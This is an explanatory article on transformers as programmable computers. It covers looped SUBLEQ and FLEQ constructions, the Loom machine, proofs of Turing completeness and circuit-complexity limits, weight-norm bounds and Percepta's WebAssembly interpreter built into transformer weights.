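The machine computes 5 − 3 as 0101 + 1101. The three lowest bits of both numbers are 101, or 5. Their total of 10 is outside the ranges for the bit worth 4, so that bit is off. The two lowest bits of both numbers are 01, or 1. Their total of 2 is in the range for the bit worth 2, so that bit is on. The other two bits are off, and the result is 0010, or 2.

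For the branch, layer 7 must recognise numbers that are negative or zero. A negative number has its top bit at +1, and zero has all N bits at −1, so the flag is

flag = ReLU(top bit) + ReLU(1 − N − sum of all bits).

The second term is 1 when every bit is −1, and 0 otherwise. Layers 8 and 9 then set each bit of the program counter with a version of the ReLU conditional. If p is a bit of the counter plus 1 and c the same bit of the jump address, the new bit is

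2·ReLU(p − flag) + 2·ReLU(c − (1 − flag)) − 1.

When the flag is 1, the first term vanishes, leaving c, and when it is 0, the second term vanishes, leaving p.

A transformer in a loop has no built-in way to stop, so every program ends with an instruction that changes nothing. It subtracts a cell that holds 0 from a cell that holds −1. The result is still −1, and a negative result makes the machine jump to the address given in the instruction, which here is the instruction's own address. Any further passes leave the matrix as it is.

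Sources disagree about the number of layers. Lemma 4 of the published paper gives ten, which matches the table: 1 for the fetch, 1 for the operands, 3 for subtraction, 1 for the write, 3 for branching and 1 for error correction. The preprint by Giannou and colleagues gives nine for the same steps. It also notes that subtraction can use the MLP in the preceding layer, which may explain the lower number. *Can You Train a Computer?*, a later account by Papailiopoulos (2026), one of the designers, also gives nine. It then describes a trained SUBLEQ transformer and a four-layer version that an AI agent wrote.

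### Programs that cannot change themselves

In the original SUBLEQ, instructions and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite its own instructions. Giannou and colleagues store them separately. They prove that this version loses no computing power in principle by translating programs for the Minsky machine into it. The Minsky machine is known to be universal if its registers can hold arbitrarily large numbers, and it has only two instructions. One adds 1 to a register, and the other subtracts 1 or, if the register is already zero, jumps to another instruction. Adding 1 takes one SUBLEQ instruction, which subtracts a cell that holds −1, and the other instruction takes five.

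The separation makes some ordinary programs harder to write. SUBLEQ has no instruction for reading the cell whose address is stored in cell x. Programmers normally get around this by writing programs that overwrite an address inside one of their own later instructions. When the instructions are fixed, a program that reads the x-th element of a list has to test x against every possible position and keep a separate piece of code for each.

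The SUBLEQ interpreter in ALTA has no such restriction, since any cell can hold data or part of an instruction. It is also shallower, with three layers and five attention heads per instruction. Shaw and colleagues checked it with unit tests on simple SUBLEQ programs.

*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) constructs a 23-layer ReLU network, without attention, that executes SUBLEQ in a loop. The network handles one bit per pass and carries over to the next, so an operation on N-bit numbers takes N passes. Attention is therefore not essential for a universal machine, though it can reduce the number of layers needed. Giannou and colleagues point out that a plain ReLU network needs more layers to compute x² more accurately, while their attention-based version needs about two at any accuracy.

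The machine executes only one instruction per pass, however many columns the matrix has, so a thousand dependent steps take at least a thousand passes. A looped transformer built for one task can sometimes work on many positions at once. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer construction that follows p chained inductions in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes, or 11 passes for a chain of 1,000.

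### Why long runs need error correction

Every soft lookup has a small error. During a write, this error affects the whole memory, because each unselected cell replaces its value with an average made up almost entirely of that value. If each pass moved a stored +1 by 0.001 toward 0, it would reach 0 after 1,000 passes and the bit's original value would be lost.

The tenth layer prevents the errors from building up. All the correct entries are −1, 0 or +1. If an entry b is off by at most ε, and ε is below 1/2, the MLP restores it with

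b ← [ReLU(b + 1 − ε) − ReLU(b + ε) + ReLU(b − ε) − ReLU(b − 1 + ε)] / (1 − 2ε) − 1.

This function is flat around −1, 0 and +1 and rises steeply in between. With ε = 0.2, an entry of 0.9 becomes (1.7 − 1.1 + 0.7 − 0.1)/0.6 − 1 = 1, and an entry of 0.1 becomes exactly 0. Because every pass ends with exact bits, the attention only has to be sharp enough for one pass, however long the program runs.

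The proof covers every SUBLEQ program that fits in the matrix, but it assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Giannou and colleagues list the lack of a thorough finite-precision analysis among their limitations. Two of the published formulas also have a wrong sign. With the formulas as printed, a write could never lower a stored value and the branch flag would never be 0, so a program would soon go wrong. Both errors are easy to fix and don't affect the overall argument. Papailiopoulos writes that the team also tested its code on actual programs, such as sorting.

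### FLEQ: a choice of operations

Multiplying two matrices with nothing but subtraction would take a very long program. Giannou and colleagues therefore generalise SUBLEQ to an instruction they call FLEQ, which can apply any function f from a list that the designer builds into the network:

```
mem[c] = f(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] <= 0: go to instruction p
```

Cells can now hold real numbers, vectors or matrices. The branch condition has its own address, the flag, so a program can compute without branching by pointing the flag at a cell that always holds 1.

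Each function is a small transformer, called a function block, with its own attention heads and scratchpad rows. In every pass, the machine copies the operands into the block the instruction selects, runs all the blocks in parallel, and copies the selected block's result back to memory. The total depth is therefore 9 plus the depth of the deepest block, and the number of heads is the sum of the heads in all the blocks.

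| Function | Layers in its block |
|---|---|
| Multiplication of numbers or matrices | 2 |
| Addition, subtraction | 3 |
| 1/x, √x | 3 |
| Matrix transposition | 4 |

A calculator with the basic operations has 12 layers because its deepest blocks have 3 layers. A machine that inverts matrices has 13 layers because it needs transposition.

The multiplication block uses attention scores, which are dot products and therefore the entries of a matrix product. Softmax exponentiates these scores, so the designers multiply each score z by a tiny constant c and add some very large scores elsewhere in the same column, which dominate the softmax's denominator and keep it nearly constant. The weight is then proportional to e^(cz), which is close to 1 + cz when cz is small, so z can be recovered from it. For z = 12, this gives 12.75 with c = 0.01 and 12.07 with c = 0.001. A smaller c is more accurate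 in exact arithmetic, but it moves the answer into later decimal places, where a computer's rounding can destroy it.

For other functions, the designers make softmax behave like a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, by applying it to one variable score and a set of fixed ones. Each head computes one sigmoid, and the block adds the sigmoids up to approximate the function. For 1/x, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of heads, so halving the error takes about four times as many heads. The approximation fails for inputs too close to zero.

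With these blocks, complicated algorithms become short programs. To invert a matrix A, Newton's method starts from a rough guess X and repeatedly replaces it with X(2I − AX), where I is the identity matrix. The FLEQ program for this has eight instructions and an end marker. Two instructions prepare the data and the other six form a loop, so each round takes six passes. The program counts the rounds by starting a counter at a negative number, adding 1 each time, and jumping back while the counter is at most zero. Another program trains a small neural network by gradient descent, storing the small network's weights in the transformer's memory while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

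FLEQ cannot round off its errors as SUBLEQ does, because its values can be any real number, such as 0.73, so there is no nearest correct value to round to. Giannou and colleagues show that the errors add up slowly. To keep the total error below ε after T steps, each step's error must stay below ε/T. For reads and writes, the sharpness this requires grows only with the logarithm of T, so a million steps add about 14 to it. The analysis assumes that no matrix in the program magnifies an existing error. Rescaling to meet this assumption can require far smaller errors at every step.

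### Loom: 22 instructions in eight layers

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extended the SUBLEQ machine in a different direction. Loom has 22 opcodes, the codes that tell a processor which operation to perform. They include addition, bitwise logic, shifts, several kinds of jump, and reads and writes through pointers. It still works only with whole numbers, and a compiler translates programs from a subset of the C language into its instructions. Despite the larger instruction set, it has two layers fewer than Lemma 4:

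| Operation | Giannou and colleagues | Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Read the operands | 1 | 1 |
| Follow pointers and clean the operands | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract | 3 | 1 |
| Write the result | 1 | 1 |
| Branch | 3 | 2 |
| Correct errors | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** |

Loom turns every operation into a subtraction, so it doesn't need a separate circuit for each one. After the operands are read, the second layer's MLP uses the opcode to prepare two numbers, and the fourth layer subtracts the second number from the first. In the following table, B and C are the contents of the cells that the instruction's second and third addresses point to.

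| Instruction | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Add | B | −C |
| Subtract | B | C |
| Increase by 1 | B | −1 |
| Copy C into B's cell | C | 0 |
| Bitwise AND | B AND C | 0 |
| Shift left | B shifted by one bit | 0 |
| Jump if zero | B | 0 |

For logic and shifts, the second layer has already computed the result, and subtracting 0 passes it on unchanged. Multiplication is too complicated for one instruction, so Loom has an instruction that performs one step of binary long multiplication. The compiler's full routine for multiplying signed 8-bit numbers takes 24 passes.

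An instruction still has only three addresses, so Turkcan put the opcode in the first one. Loom treats a first address from 0 to 20 as an opcode, while a first address of 32 or more marks an ordinary SUBLEQ instruction. The low addresses are available because columns 0 to 31 are the scratchpad in the default configuration, and programs have no reason to use them as operands.

The LOAD and STORE instructions let a program read or write the x-th element of a list. LOAD adds an attention head in the third layer, which reads an address from memory and fetches the value stored there. STORE needs no new head because the second layer overwrites the destination address in the scratchpad, and the usual write in the fifth layer then goes to the new address. When Turkcan added STORE, each write to an 81-cell Sudoku grid went from about 400 instructions of tests and branches to four, and the whole Sudoku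 solver shrank from 1,085 instructions to 284.

### Subtraction in a single layer

The three-layer subtraction flips the bits of one number, adds 1 and then adds the other number. Loom applies the threshold method directly to the difference, so it can skip the first two steps.

To find one bit of the answer, let P be that bit's place value (4, 2 or 1 in a three-bit number). Take the bits of both numbers from that place downwards, and call the difference between the two resulting numbers D. The bit is on if D lies between −P and −1, or if D is at least P. Negative values of D correspond to borrowing from a higher place, as in subtraction by hand. In ReLUs, the bit is

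r = 2[ReLU(D + P + 1) − ReLU(D + P) + ReLU(−D) − ReLU(−D − 1) + ReLU(D − P + 1) − ReLU(D − P)] − 3,

where +1 means on and −1 means off. The three pairs test whether D is at least −P, at most −1 and at least P. For 2 − 1 in three bits, the numbers are 010 and 001:

| Place value P | Remaining bits | D | D ≥ −P | D ≤ −1 | D ≥ P | r | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 010 and 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
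| 2 | 10 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The answer is 001, which is 1.

The formula works only if the input bits are very close to their exact values, because it multiplies each one by its place value. If every bit of two 8-bit numbers were off by 0.01, D could be off by as much as 2.55, enough to change the answer. Loom therefore rounds the operands in the third layer, just before it subtracts, as well as rounding the memory and program counter at the end of each pass.

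### Running programs on Loom

The default version of Loom has a matrix of 155 rows and 1,024 columns, with room for 928 instructions and 64 memory cells. It has 4.7 million parameters, but 99.9% of them are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. A larger program may need a larger matrix, and the compiler then has to recalculate the addresses.

Turkcan's demonstration programs include a bubble sort for eight numbers (about 50 instructions), a Snake game (210), a shooting game with a three-dimensional view (531) and the Sudoku solver. Turkcan's project page adds Conway's Game of Life (570). Each pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Snake needs 84 passes for each update, which take nearly a second, and the shooting game needs about 500, which take about five seconds. Loom also comes with a conventional interpreter that executes the same instructions much faster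 without the transformer. According to the project page, the enemies in its version of the first level of *Doom* run on this interpreter instead of the transformer.

*Loom C REPL*, a page that compiles and runs simple C programs in the browser, supports 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, arrays, loops and functions that don't call themselves. It has no pointers, structures, or multiplication or division operators. Loom keeps its state in a matrix of fixed size, so each pass takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running. The interpreter from the company Percepta instead writes out an execution trace that grows as the program runs.

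Turkcan proves that the subtraction formula is correct for integers of any length, provided the input bits are exact, and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. There is no such proof in the paper for the complete machine, but Loom passed all 111 tests: 42 of single opcodes, 19 of instructions that write to more than one place or otherwise combine several heads, and 50 of compiled C programs that run for up to 1,000 steps. The transformer and the conventional interpreter agreed on every program tested. Turkcan also ran the network on a reconfigurable chip, but the only result reported from the chip is that Loom correctly increased a 5 to a 6.

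The tests don't rule out errors in untested cases. According to the paper, Loom recognises a SUBLEQ instruction by the bit worth 32 in its first address. That bit is off in addresses 64 to 95, which are half of the default memory, and the paper doesn't explain how SUBLEQ would work with a first operand stored there. This may never affect compiled programs, since they can use the other 21 opcodes.

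Loom also has known failure conditions. A conventional computer can stop with an error if a program follows a pointer to an invalid address, but an attention head always returns something. If a pointer in Loom is out of range, the head reads from or writes to an unintended column, and the program continues with the wrong data. The instruction FIND searches memory for a value and returns its position. If the value is missing, FIND may return the position of a similar one. If the value occurs twice, FIND averages the two positions bit by bit, so matches in cells 4 (100) and 6 (110) produce a middle bit that is neither on nor off. The compiler assumes that the values are unique and doesn't check.

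## What is proved about the computing power of transformers

Turkcan's Loom and the SUBLEQ machine it extends have a fixed number of memory cells, but theorists usually study transformers on inputs of any length. They have proved that a transformer can compute anything a computer can under some assumptions about what it may use, and that under others it cannot tell whether a string contains an even number of ones.

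### What "Turing complete" means

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move the head. As far as anyone knows, for every algorithm there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing.

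A kind of network is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some network of that kind gives the same answers. This requires unlimited memory, because the machine's tape can be arbitrarily long. A transformer can store the tape in more precise numbers, a longer text, or a larger network. The theorems differ in which of these may grow and how fast, how many steps the simulation takes, and whether attention is hard or softmax.

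### Unlimited precision and the objection to it

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, simulate a Turing machine with one encoder layer, which reads the input, and three decoder layers, which produce one output vector for each step of the machine. The vector holds the machine's state and the symbol under the head, and becomes part of the input for the next step. The tape itself is not stored anywhere, so the decoder has to work out the next symbol from the execution trace:

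1. The first layer applies the rule table to every recorded step, which gives the symbols written and the moves.
2. The second layer averages the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1. After right, right, left, the average is 1/3 over three moves, so the head is on cell 1.
3. The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on that cell and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

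For a machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, the vectors need only 49 components. But the components must have unlimited precision, because the position encodings must stay distinct however long the machine runs. The journal version, *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), also names hard attention as an assumption in its abstract.

Pérez and colleagues showed that their result does not hold with fixed precision. Without position encodings, their transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols, because attention takes averages. It therefore gives the same output for "ab" and "aabb", so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is odd or even. With fixed precision, a position encoding can take only finitely many values, so adding it is equivalent to enlarging the alphabet, and the same limitation remains.

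### A simulation with fixed precision, step by step

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with one layer, one attention head and a fixed number of bits can simulate a Post machine, which keeps its data in a queue and is as powerful as a Turing machine. The transformer's context window serves as the queue.

Each token pairs a tape symbol with a state. The window holds s tokens, where s is the number of tape cells the computation needs. To write the next token, the transformer takes the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest, and looks up the rule for that pair. The oldest token then leaves the window.

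For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number written lowest digit first. In the state "carry", it turns a 1 into a 0 and keeps carrying, or turns a 0 into a 1 and changes to "done". The input 1, 1, 0 stands for 3, and a blank (#) fills the fourth place in the window.

| Symbols in the window, oldest first | Oldest symbol | Newest state | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, # | 1 | carry | 0, carry |
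| 1, 0, #, 0 | 1 | carry | 0, carry |
| 0, #, 0, 0 | 0 | carry | 1, done |
| #, 0, 0, 1 | # | done | halt |

The symbols after the blank are now 0, 0, 1, which stands for 4.

To produce each token, the layer works as follows:

1. The position encoding adds 2 to one component of the oldest token's vector and 1 to the same component of the newest token's. The others get 0.
2. The head uses this component as the key, and the newest token's query is 1. In the first row of the table, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 1, so hard attention selects the oldest token.
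3. The head copies the oldest symbol into empty components of the newest token's residual stream, which already contains the newest state.
4. The MLP looks up the rule for that symbol and state, and the output layer writes the resulting token.

The head also copies the position mark. In a full window, the newest token's marks sum to 1 + 2 = 3. While the window is filling, no token has the mark 2, so the head selects the newest token itself and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. When the sum is 2, the MLP writes another blank.

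A Turing machine can also move left, but symbols in a queue move only one way. To simulate a left move, the transformer has to move symbols from the front of the queue to the back until it reaches the required cell, so t steps on s cells can take on the order of t·s tokens. But the window only needs to be as long as the memory, however long the run. Li and Wang also prove the converse, that a Turing machine can simulate such a transformer by storing its last s tokens. Fixed-size transformers with a window of length s therefore solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with about s cells. These include puzzles such as Sokoban, which need a moderate amount of memory but probably a very large amount of time.

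The weights stay the same for longer inputs, but the position encoding changes because it has to put the mark 2 at a distance that depends on the window length. This dependence is why the objection about fixed precision does not apply to the construction. The construction also requires knowing in advance how much memory the computation will need.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can simulate a universal Turing machine if its output is placed in a queue. The model reads a window at the front of a long string, its output goes to the end of the string, and the window moves forward by one symbol. In normal text generation, by contrast, new text directly follows the text the model has just read. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine into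 2,027 rules, each of which matches two symbols and appends one or two. The rules that append two are essential, since the string could never grow without them. They then wrote a single system prompt and checked that the model, always choosing its most likely token, applied every rule correctly. No other cases can arise, so this finite check covers runs of any length.

### Softmax attention and low precision

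The proofs by Pérez and colleagues and by Li and Wang both rely on hard attention. With softmax, a lookup becomes less precise as more tokens share the attention weight. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate a counter machine, which needs only counting, a task that averaging does well. The machine is similar to the Minsky machine behind the universality proof for SUBLEQ. Each token the transformer writes names the transition the machine has just taken, and a counter's current value is its starting value plus the changes made by all the transitions in the text so far.

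For example, to test whether a string has an even number of a's, the transformer writes "subtract 2" while the count is above zero and "accept" when it is zero. For four a's, the count goes 4, 2, 0, and the transformer accepts. For three a's, the count goes 3, 1, −1, where no rule applies, so the input is rejected.

Their attention scores are multiplied by log n, where n is the length of the text, so attention gets sharper as the text grows. Counts contain no information about order, so without position encodings the method can handle every computable property that depends only on how often each letter occurs, but it cannot recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues add a relative position encoding, which is the same for every Turing machine. The transformer then writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes where each letter occurred. For an input of 20 letters,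 this takes more than two million tokens before the simulation begins.

The counting rules belong to C-RASP, for which length generalization is guaranteed under an idealised training procedure. In experiments on binary arithmetic, transformers trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols scored 100% on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols when they used relative positions, and 0% when they did not.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein accept a larger network in exchange for a fast simulation at low precision. Every component of the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1. The highest attention score therefore always exceeds the next by a wide margin, so a moderately sharp softmax is enough, and extra MLPs remove the remaining error by rounding.

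Each token in the trace records the new state, the symbols written and the head movements. At regular intervals the transformer also writes out the head's position in binary, and its layers add up the moves made since the last time it did so. To read a cell, it runs a binary search for the latest token that wrote to that cell. This search takes one layer for each bit of the position. Depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the time limit.

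In a second version, the transformer occasionally writes down the tape contents, the state and the head positions, and continues from this summary alone. The size of the network then depends on the memory used instead of the running time. The transformer writes summaries rarely enough that the total number of tokens stays proportional to the number of steps.

Brösamle and Eckstein also wrote a compiler that turns Turing machines into working transformers and checked it on randomly generated machines. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

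The table compares the constructions for a run of t steps using s tape cells, ignoring constant factors and input length. In the last two rows, t and s are limits fixed in advance wherever they determine precision or network size.

| Construction | Attention | Precision | Network size | Outputs written | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Fixed | t | t |
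| Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | Fixed, except position encoding | t·s | s |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grows with t | Fixed | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full trace | Softmax | log log t | Depth and width log t | t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | Softmax | log log s | Depth and width log s | t | s |

### The limits of a single pass

All these transformers run many times. A transformer that has to answer in one pass, with a fixed number of layers, is far weaker. Theorists describe its limits with circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and the number of gate layers stays constant. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and each can take any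 number of inputs.

TC⁰ circuits can simulate a transformer because its main operation over many positions is a weighted average. Majority gates can add and compare n numbers in a fixed number of layers, provided the numbers have only about log n bits. A fixed number of gate layers can therefore simulate each transformer layer.

TC⁰ contains multiplication and sorting, but under standard conjectures in complexity theory it excludes some problems with long chains of dependent steps. Two examples are graph connectivity (determining whether a path leads from one point of a network to another) and working out the final order of five objects after a long list of rearrangements.

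*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if the input includes enough blank tokens. Every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical formula whose variables range over positions in the input. For an input of length n, a formula with k variables has nᵏ possible assignments, and each blank token handles one of them. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula for all assignments at once.

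Fixed precision lowers the limit further. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that fixed-precision encoders cannot recognize a simple language in TC⁰, the strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones.

### Hard attention without counting

Theorists know exactly which languages are recognised by one idealised transformer, which has masked hard attention and no position encodings (Angluin, Chiang and Yang, 2023). Masking means that each position can attend only to earlier ones. Each head must also choose a single position, taking the first or the last when several tie, whereas the hard attention in the proofs above averages the tied positions.

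These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once. It is star-free if "or", "not" and "followed by" are enough to define it, without the star, the operator for unlimited repetition. The proof uses B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false.

A B-RASP program can check that a string alternates between a and b. Each position retrieves the letter before it and sets a flag if that letter matches its own. The last position then checks for any flags. No B-RASP program can check whether the number of a's is even, because the language of such strings is regular but not star-free. Attention heads that average over tied positions instead of choosing one can compare proportions. Pérez and colleagues use this to recognise strings with more a's than b's, which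 no finite automaton can do.

### What extra depth adds

A transformer can go beyond TC⁰ if its depth grows slightly with the length of the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that looped transformers can recognise every regular language by repeating a block about log₂ n times on an input of length n. Each input symbol can be treated as a function from the current state to the next. Combining neighbouring functions in pairs reduces eight functions to four, then two, then one, so a string of 1,000 symbols takes 10 rounds. With 8 layers in the loop and 9 after it, the total is 89 layers. The same weights work for every input length.

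For graph connectivity, the transformer first records which pairs of points are directly linked. In each round, it then checks each pair of points i and j for a midpoint k with known paths from i to k and from k to j, which doubles the length of the paths it can detect. A graph with 1,000 points requires 10 rounds and 38 layers in total, plus a billion blank tokens, one for each combination of i, k and j.

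Merrill and Sabharwal show that the alternatives to increasing depth are less efficient. A transformer remains in TC⁰ if it writes only about log n tokens before answering, or if its width grows polynomially. Much less depth also seems unlikely to suffice. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* relates transformers to a standard model of parallel computers, in which all known methods for connectivity in sparse graphs seem to need about log n rounds.

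Without the loop, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize a regular language on strings of up to n symbols, so 32 layers can handle up to 64 symbols and 80 layers up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it omits the rounding up. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on the rearrangement problem, each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula.

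With enough blank tokens, a transformer that repeats a block about (log n)ᵈ times can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class solved by circuits of that depth with majority gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the upper bound to softmax attention and shows that constant precision lowers it to ACᵈ, whose circuits have no majority gates. Even with this many loops, transformers probably can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve quickly, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, because nobody knows how to split them into parallel parts. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve these problems.

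### Small weights and short programs

The theorems so far concern what weights can compute. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, asks how large the weights have to be. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considers looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed number δ. Write ‖θ‖ᵖ for the sum of the absolute values of all weights, each raised to the power p. For the network with the smallest such sum that computes the function,

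‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. For p = 2 the sum is the quantity that weight decay, a standard training technique, pushes down.

Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so the smallest sum is essentially a count of non-zero weights. One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If a network has m non-zero weights and its unused parts are removed, listing the location of each weight takes about log₂ m bits. The list and a fixed simulator together form a program of about m·log₂ m bits, so the shortest program is no longer than this.

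The other half builds a looped transformer that runs a stored program. The bits of the program determine which entries of a large matrix are non-zero. This is efficient because a location carries a lot of information: choosing one place out of 1,024, for example, conveys 10 bits. The network then works in three stages:

1. Two counters step through the rows and columns of the matrix. For each row, in units of δ, a hidden unit computes ReLU(entry + row marker − 1), which is 1 only if the entry is non-zero and the counter has selected that row.
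2. The network decodes the program from these entries and writes it into its context.
3. A universal machine, built from a fixed number of weights, runs the program on the input.

The formula is accurate only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's construction has about 375,000 non-zero entries.

Musat suggests that the theorem could help explain why small weights make networks generalise better, since short programs tend to explain data better. But the theorem applies only to the network with the smallest possible norm. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no training method can be guaranteed to find that network. Musat also considered networks with independently drawn random weights. As the width grows without limit, either small norms almost never occur or almost none of the networks ever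 produce output.

### Why universality predicts little

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single fixed transformer can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. This is another existence proof and does not concern trained models.

The result on Gemini 1.5 Pro concerns a particular trained model, but a lookup table with 2,027 entries would pass the same test. Nearly all the computing power comes from the string and the procedure that moves the window along it. The result shows that the model can follow a long list of short rules without a mistake, but it reveals little about how the model would sort a list or check a proof when asked directly. Running those tasks through the universal machine would take a huge number of steps, and the user would have to supply the program.

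The limits on a single pass are more specific, but they apply to inputs of unbounded length. If the input length has a maximum, a transformer with enough layers and width can solve the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity construction needs only 32 layers for graphs of up to 128 points. Trained models may still do worse than such constructions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which transformers had more trouble learning connectivity as the graphs grew.

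## Working interpreters and compiled code inside language models

Speed matters little in most of the universality proofs. In March 2026 the company Percepta described a transformer that executes compiled C programs for millions of steps on an ordinary processor. Later that year, programmers added processors and arithmetic circuits to existing language models, and AI systems themselves began to write network weights.

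### Percepta's interpreter

The weights of Percepta's transformer implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that compilers for C and other languages can target. The prompt contains the program, and the transformer writes out the execution trace token by token (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). The network has a residual stream of 36 numbers and seven layers, each with 18 attention heads that use two-dimensional queries and keys. Excluding the vocabulary matrices, it has about 63,500 weights.

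WebAssembly keeps its working values on a stack. An instruction such as "add" removes the top two values and puts their sum in their place. To compute 3 + 5, the transformer writes:

| Instruction | Value written, as four bytes | Change in stack depth | Stack depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 03 00 00 00 | +1 | 1 |
| Push 5 | 05 00 00 00 | +1 | 2 |
| Add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 | 1 |

A final instruction outputs the 8. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

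Because the trace can only grow, the network computes the current state from the record of past changes. For the stack depth, it averages all the changes and multiplies the average by the number of changes, much as the construction by Pérez and colleagues locates its tape head. The program counter, which Tzamos calls the instruction pointer, is also a running sum. The multiplication is easy because Percepta's MLPs are gated, meaning they multiply the ReLU of one number by another number.

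Reading a value from memory takes a lookup. A write to address j has the key (2j, −j²), one of the address encodings introduced earlier, and a read from address i has the query (i, 1). Their dot product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The first term is the same for every key, and the second is zero only when j equals i. The right address therefore wins, and always by at least 1. A copy of the post from 22 March prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign, and with that key the lookup fails:

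| Address j | Score for i = 3, key (2j, −j²) | Score for i = 3, key (2j, j²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 55 |

Every read would return the contents of the highest address. The text next to the formula calls the j² term a penalty, so the formula almost certainly contains a misprint.

Even with the correct key, if a program has written to the same address twice, both entries get the same score, and the head would average the old value with the new one. Adding a small number to the key's second component would break the tie, provided the number grows with every step and never reaches 1. Large memories also need precise arithmetic, because a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, which is j² for address 4,096.

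### Searching a million entries

A language model normally compares each query with every earlier key. The millionth token takes a million comparisons per head, and the number of comparisons for the whole trace grows with the square of its length.

Two-dimensional keys make hard attention faster to compute. Each key is a point in the plane, the query is a direction, and hard attention picks the point furthest in that direction. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Along the relevant side of the outline, the scores rise to one peak and then fall, so a program can find the peak by repeatedly halving the range. This takes about 20 steps for a million points. Percepta's decoder updates the outline as new tokens arrive.

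The search is faster, but the weights and the output stay the same. The method relies on hard attention, since softmax uses the scores of all the keys. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax with the k highest scores, which would take on the order of k + log n steps for n entries.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU, or at least 6,000 instructions per second. The main demonstration is a Sudoku solver, which finished a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, three minutes is enough for 5.4 million tokens. Tzamos also reports 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus, and contrasts this with trained networks that fail on them. But the accuracy doesn't come from any skill at Sudoku in the network, because a correct solver always gives the right answer if the interpreter executes it faithfully.

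### Missing details and the case for tools

The post came without code or weights. Some programmers who discussed it online couldn't tell whether Percepta had trained the network or calculated its weights. The post is confusing on this point because it says the model "learns" an interpreter. By 25 March Percepta had released its code, *transformer-vm*, under an open-source licence. An unfinished port to another software library, *mlx-transformer-vm*, lists the original's components, which include a language for describing computations, a scheduler and a module for constructing the weights analytically, so the weights come from a compiler. According to PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, Percepta also published a second post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, about turning programs into weights.

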